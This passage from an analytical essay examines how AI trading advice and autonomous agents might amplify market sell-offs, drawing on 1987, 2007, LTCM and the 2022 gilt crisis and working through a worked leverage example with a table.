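The comparison is strongest for rules that require sales after a loss or a rise in volatility. Portfolio insurance, VaR limits and the VIX products of 2018 worked this way. Investors can follow such rules without AI, and Kohli cites an estimate that they already have up to $2 trillion in strategies that manage volatility. AI could spread these rules to people who have never used them. In a March 2026 survey of 938 American investors, also cited by Kohli, 62% used AI tools for investment decisions and 22% used them to help manage a portfolio.

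People can ignore a trading rule. Many portfolio insurers did so in 1987, which probably limited the crash. But this safeguard exists only while a person has to approve trades. An agent that trades on its own lacks it unless its designers build in a pause, so the number of agents allowed to trade on their own matters more than the number of firms that use AI.

But human judgment is not always safer. In August 2007, managers who decided to sell after three bad days missed the rebound on the fourth. A rule that made them wait would have served them better, if their lenders had allowed them to wait.

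### The same AI model with and without debt

ESRB (2025), a report by advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board, treats leverage and common exposures as separate sources of risk to the financial system. This distinction matters for AI, as an invented example shows.

Suppose a group of shares is worth 100 in total. Investors who all use the same AI model own 20, and other investors own the remaining 80. These other investors want to hold 1% more shares for every 1% the price falls. Bad news then lowers the price by 4%.

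If the AI users have no debt and keep their shares, the fall stops at 4%. If they instead follow advice from the model to sell 2% of their holdings for every 1% the price falls, the loop gain is 2 × 20 / 80, or 0.5, so the total fall is 8%.

Suppose instead that the model gives no such advice, but the users have leverage of 3 and must keep it there. They still have to sell 2% of their holdings for every 1% fall in the price, because L − 1 is 2, and the total fall is still 8%. At leverage of 4, the loop gain is 0.75 and the price falls by 16%. At leverage of 5, the loop gain reaches 1 and the price keeps falling until someone else steps in.

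The last column of the table shows what happens if half of the users switch to a second model, which advises them to keep their shares.

| AI users | Total fall, one model | Total fall, two models |
|---|---|---|
| No debt, keep their shares | 4% | 4% |
| No debt, sell when advised to | 8% | 5.3% |
| Leverage of 3 | 8% | 8% |
| Leverage of 4 | 16% | 16% |

The second model helps when the selling comes from advice, but it doesn't help borrowers who already own the same shares, because their lenders' demands don't depend on which model they use. It would help if it had led half of them to buy something else in the first place. If borrowers with leverage of 3 owned only 10 of the shares and ordinary investors owned the other 90, the price would fall by about 5.1%. More varied models would probably have helped the quantitative funds of 2007 by leading them to buy different shares.

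The sceptics are therefore right that diversity among models is a poor remedy for leverage, but it doesn't follow that users without debt are harmless. Investors who follow the same advice to sell can move the price as much as borrowers can. The harm they cause is easier to stop, because a supplier can correct bad advice and a client without debt can wait for the price to recover. A borrower that misses a margin call loses its collateral, which the lender may then sell.

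AI may also lead investors to borrow more. The quantitative funds of 2007 needed more leverage as competition reduced their profits. If AI makes profitable patterns easier to find, competition may reduce profits again, and funds may respond by borrowing more. This is speculation, but hedge funds are the obvious place to check because they already borrow heavily.

### Public formulas and opaque models

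The formula behind portfolio insurance was public and did not change during the crash, so traders could estimate how much the insurers still had to sell. The VIX products of 2018 had the same weakness. Rivals would find it harder to exploit an AI model whose next trade they cannot calculate.

Opacity also makes sell-offs worse. In Gennotte and Leland's model of the 1987 crash, forced sales do far less damage if buyers know that the sellers have no bad news. Buyers who see heavy selling by AI agents may not know whether the agents have found a problem or reached a loss limit, so they are likely to hold back.

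In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, Brunnermeier (2026) expects a deeper problem, which he calls asymmetric understanding. AI agents can learn how people think, but people may be unable to understand the agents' decisions, even in principle. Prices would then be harder to interpret, and central banks would be at a disadvantage in dealing with markets. He recommends separating some markets so that people could still run them if necessary, and simplifying central banks' rules.

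Brunnermeier's argument is about where AI may lead. Today's LLM traders can explain their decisions in words, although Kohli cites research that found these explanations unreliable. Older crises also involved opacity. LTCM hid its trades from its dealers, and few buyers of mortgage CDOs could have described the underlying loans.

A clearer difference is that an AI supplier can change the model its users rely on. During a crisis, it could alter the model and stop the selling within hours, which nobody could do for the portfolio insurers as a group. It could also release a faulty update that reached every user on the same day. The past episodes are little guide to which is more likely.

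### Many clients and a few suppliers

A handful of firms did much of the selling in the 1987 crash, and in 1998 the Federal Reserve could gather LTCM's main creditors in one building. Kohli argues that the common element used to be a strategy chosen by a few institutions and is now a model chosen by millions of clients, and officials cannot negotiate with that many people.

They could call a few AI suppliers instead, but a supplier may not know what its users own, and it has no duty to support the market. It also has no reason to put up money as LTCM's creditors did, because it would not lose the money its users had borrowed.

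The contrast between past crises and AI is weaker for the UK pension crisis, in which managers of pooled funds couldn't collect cash from their many small clients in time. The same problem could recur if AI agents end up managing borrowed money for many small investors. But most individual investors borrow little or nothing against their shares, so margin calls should force far fewer of them to sell.

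### Recognizing forced sales

An AI trader might notice that forced selling by other funds had lowered a price, and decide to buy. In August 2007, doing so would have earned a good return for anyone who could wait for prices to recover. If AI helped more investors recognize forced sales, the next episode might be milder.

The same knowledge can make a fall worse. Traders sold ahead of the portfolio insurers in 1987, and hedge funds appear to have waited for gilts to get cheaper in 2022. In research that Knowledge at Wharton describes, speculators would go further and try to provoke the sales.

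Hansen and Lee's experiment does not show which of these is more likely, because its traders had no debts and never had to sell. Speed probably helps sellers more than buyers, because an AI agent can sell in a fraction of a second but can buy only if its owner has set money aside, which was Grossman's concern in 1987.
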